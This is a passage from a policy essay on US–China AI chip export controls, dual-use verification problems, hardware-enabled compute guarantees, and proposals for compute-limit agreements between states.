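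So far, denial has led to escalation and then quickly to bargaining. Bargaining was possible because each government could hurt the other and could lift its own restrictions in exchange for relief from the other's. That supports the case for interdependence. It also suggests a drawback of the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would prevent the president from offering sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a deal. The episode is only a partial test of chip denial, though, because tariffs were also in dispute and the Affiliates Rule covered much more than chips.

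### Why civilian AI does not reassure anyone

China might try to reassure the United States by promising to use its chips only for civilian purposes, but Washington would have great difficulty checking that. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why by comparing technologies on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

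Low distinguishability means inspectors must look more closely to detect cheating. High integration makes close inspection more dangerous, because inspectors may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 military technologies.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements that rely on spying or limited inspections |
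| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

States accept inspectors in nuclear power stations because a power station reveals little about tanks or aircraft. AI falls in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" for arms control. An inspector might need access to a model's inner workings to establish what it is for, and that access could expose other uses, since the same model may run in a bank and a military headquarters.

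Kot adds that suspicion depends on the country as well as the technology. Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips worries the US government less than China's progress does, though the chips are similar. Kot attributes the difference partly to China's political system. Foreigners find it harder to believe that a civilian buyer will remain civilian when its government has more influence over private companies and when the country's civilian and military industries work more closely together.

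According to Kot, American controls became so broad because Xi's government drew companies and the military closer together. From the 1990s, the United States had generally approved dual-use exports to civilian buyers in China and refused those that would directly strengthen the armed forces. As American officials lost confidence that they could separate civilian buyers from the military, they moved towards restrictions on the whole country, which made the controls look like an attack on China's economy. Kot cautions that this account rests on a single case study and that American perceptions of China may be mistaken.

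Beijing has the same problem with the United States. Kot cites research finding that public and private institutions work together even more closely in American defence innovation than in China's. A Chinese official who knows that US forces used Anthropic's Claude to select targets in Iran has little reason to treat an American company's data centre as harmless. Neither side can reassure the other just by keeping its AI civilian, because the other cannot tell whether it has.

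In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise. A "cartel" of leading states and companies could require military systems to use distinct hardware, watermarks or safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid being shut out of large markets. The proposal would help states that want to show which of their systems are military, but a state planning to cheat could still put an unmarked civilian model into a weapon.

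### Chips that carry assurances

A chip could report on its own use without revealing its owner's secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI accelerator in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could encrypt the data and sign statements about the accelerator's work. The processors in a data centre could combine their records into one statement, for example that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its signing keys, and it could also destroy the accelerator.

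Such devices could confirm roughly where a chip is, how much compute a training run used and how a model scored on a safety test. Their owners could also program them to enforce rules, such as a rule blocking very large training runs unless several governments approve.

Some of these uses directly address the fear of falling behind. A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), distinguishes guarantees that preserve the balance of power from guarantees that protect only a rival's sovereignty. To preserve the balance, the leader could let its rival run the leader's best model on sealed chips in the rival's territory. The rival could use the model in private and the leader could not withdraw it, but the rival could not copy it or remove its safeguards. This would partly solve the commitment problem, because the rival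 would not have to trust the leader's promises about the future.

A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader keep its advantage if it could prove that it was not developing anything that could defeat the follower's nuclear deterrent. Leaders would prefer this kind of guarantee because they would give up less. Aarne and Petrie expect followers to be wary of it, because by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, the follower might be too weak to bargain. Verifying the promise could also require monitoring the leader's entire research system.

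Even a working device could not detect a user's intentions, such as whether someone searching a program for flaws plans to repair or exploit them. An army could also replace the sealed chip in a drone with an ordinary one when war began. States that make chips could resume producing unsealed ones, so no agreement of this kind would bind them forever.

Petrie and colleagues estimate that such an agreement should be stable anyway if cheating gives a state at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race, an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning is no more than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance. A simple calculation gives nearly the same limit. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01. But if a compounding lead made winning worth 3, by the same calculation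 the agreement would hold only if the risk of catastrophe exceeded about 56 per cent.

Much of the technology did not exist when Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025. Nvidia's GPUs could encrypt and help verify some of their work, but not yet work spread over many GPUs. No suitable standards existed for protecting AI chips against tampering. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but thought that strong physical security and reliable verification could take several years. Companies have installed millions of chips without these devices. Owners could fit seals and cameras to existing servers, but these would provide weaker assurance.

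China and the United States would also have to trust the device itself, and each would suspect a hidden flaw in the other's design. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two guarantee processors, one from each side, and locking the chip if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also dismantle one device in every thousand. If a cheat had altered 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 100 altered devices, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Sampling would therefore work better against secret large-scale training than against the theft of a model, which might take only one altered device.

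Petrie and colleagues hoped that export controls would create demand for secure chips. They pointed to the security requirements in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States has since repealed. The Chip Security Act could revive some of that demand, but tracking a chip's location falls far short of guaranteeing what it does.

### Whether states could agree to limit compute

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) think that any attempt to negotiate limits on AI would help China. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, they call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any visible change. They expect China to cheat while American law holds American companies to the agreement, as they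 say happened with Soviet arms control. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and access to cloud computing as broadly as possible. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section setting out the technical part of this case.

They are right that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and Vaynman and Volpe agree. Compute is easier to count. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* identifies it as a promising point of control because chips are physical objects and leading models need thousands of them. Controls can work even if some chips get through, since a cheater has to assemble a large cluster. Satellites can find some of those clusters, including Horinger. A limit on the size of data centres would therefore be much easier to verify than a ban on military uses.

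Such a limit would still become less effective as algorithms improved, and Lamberth and Scharre note that it would do little to control models that developers have already trained. They also find that states rarely give up weapons they consider very valuable, which is why bans on chemical weapons have worked better than nuclear disarmament. Describing AI as a decisive weapon makes an agreement harder to reach.

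Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also has a verification problem. To deny China chips, the United States must know where chips go after they are sold, and Dodge and Hochberg describe current enforcement as leaky. Better tracking would help both an embargo and a treaty, but an embargo has the advantage of not needing China's consent. However, Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the chokepoints will last only five to ten years, and they say little about how China might behave while it waits.

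The hardest part of a treaty may be agreeing on a ratio, because China would have little reason to lock in the present American lead of about eight to one, and the United States would have little reason to accept equality. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three-fifths of the American tonnage in battleships. Spies could verify this fairly well, because warships are easy to recognise, but Japan resented the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.
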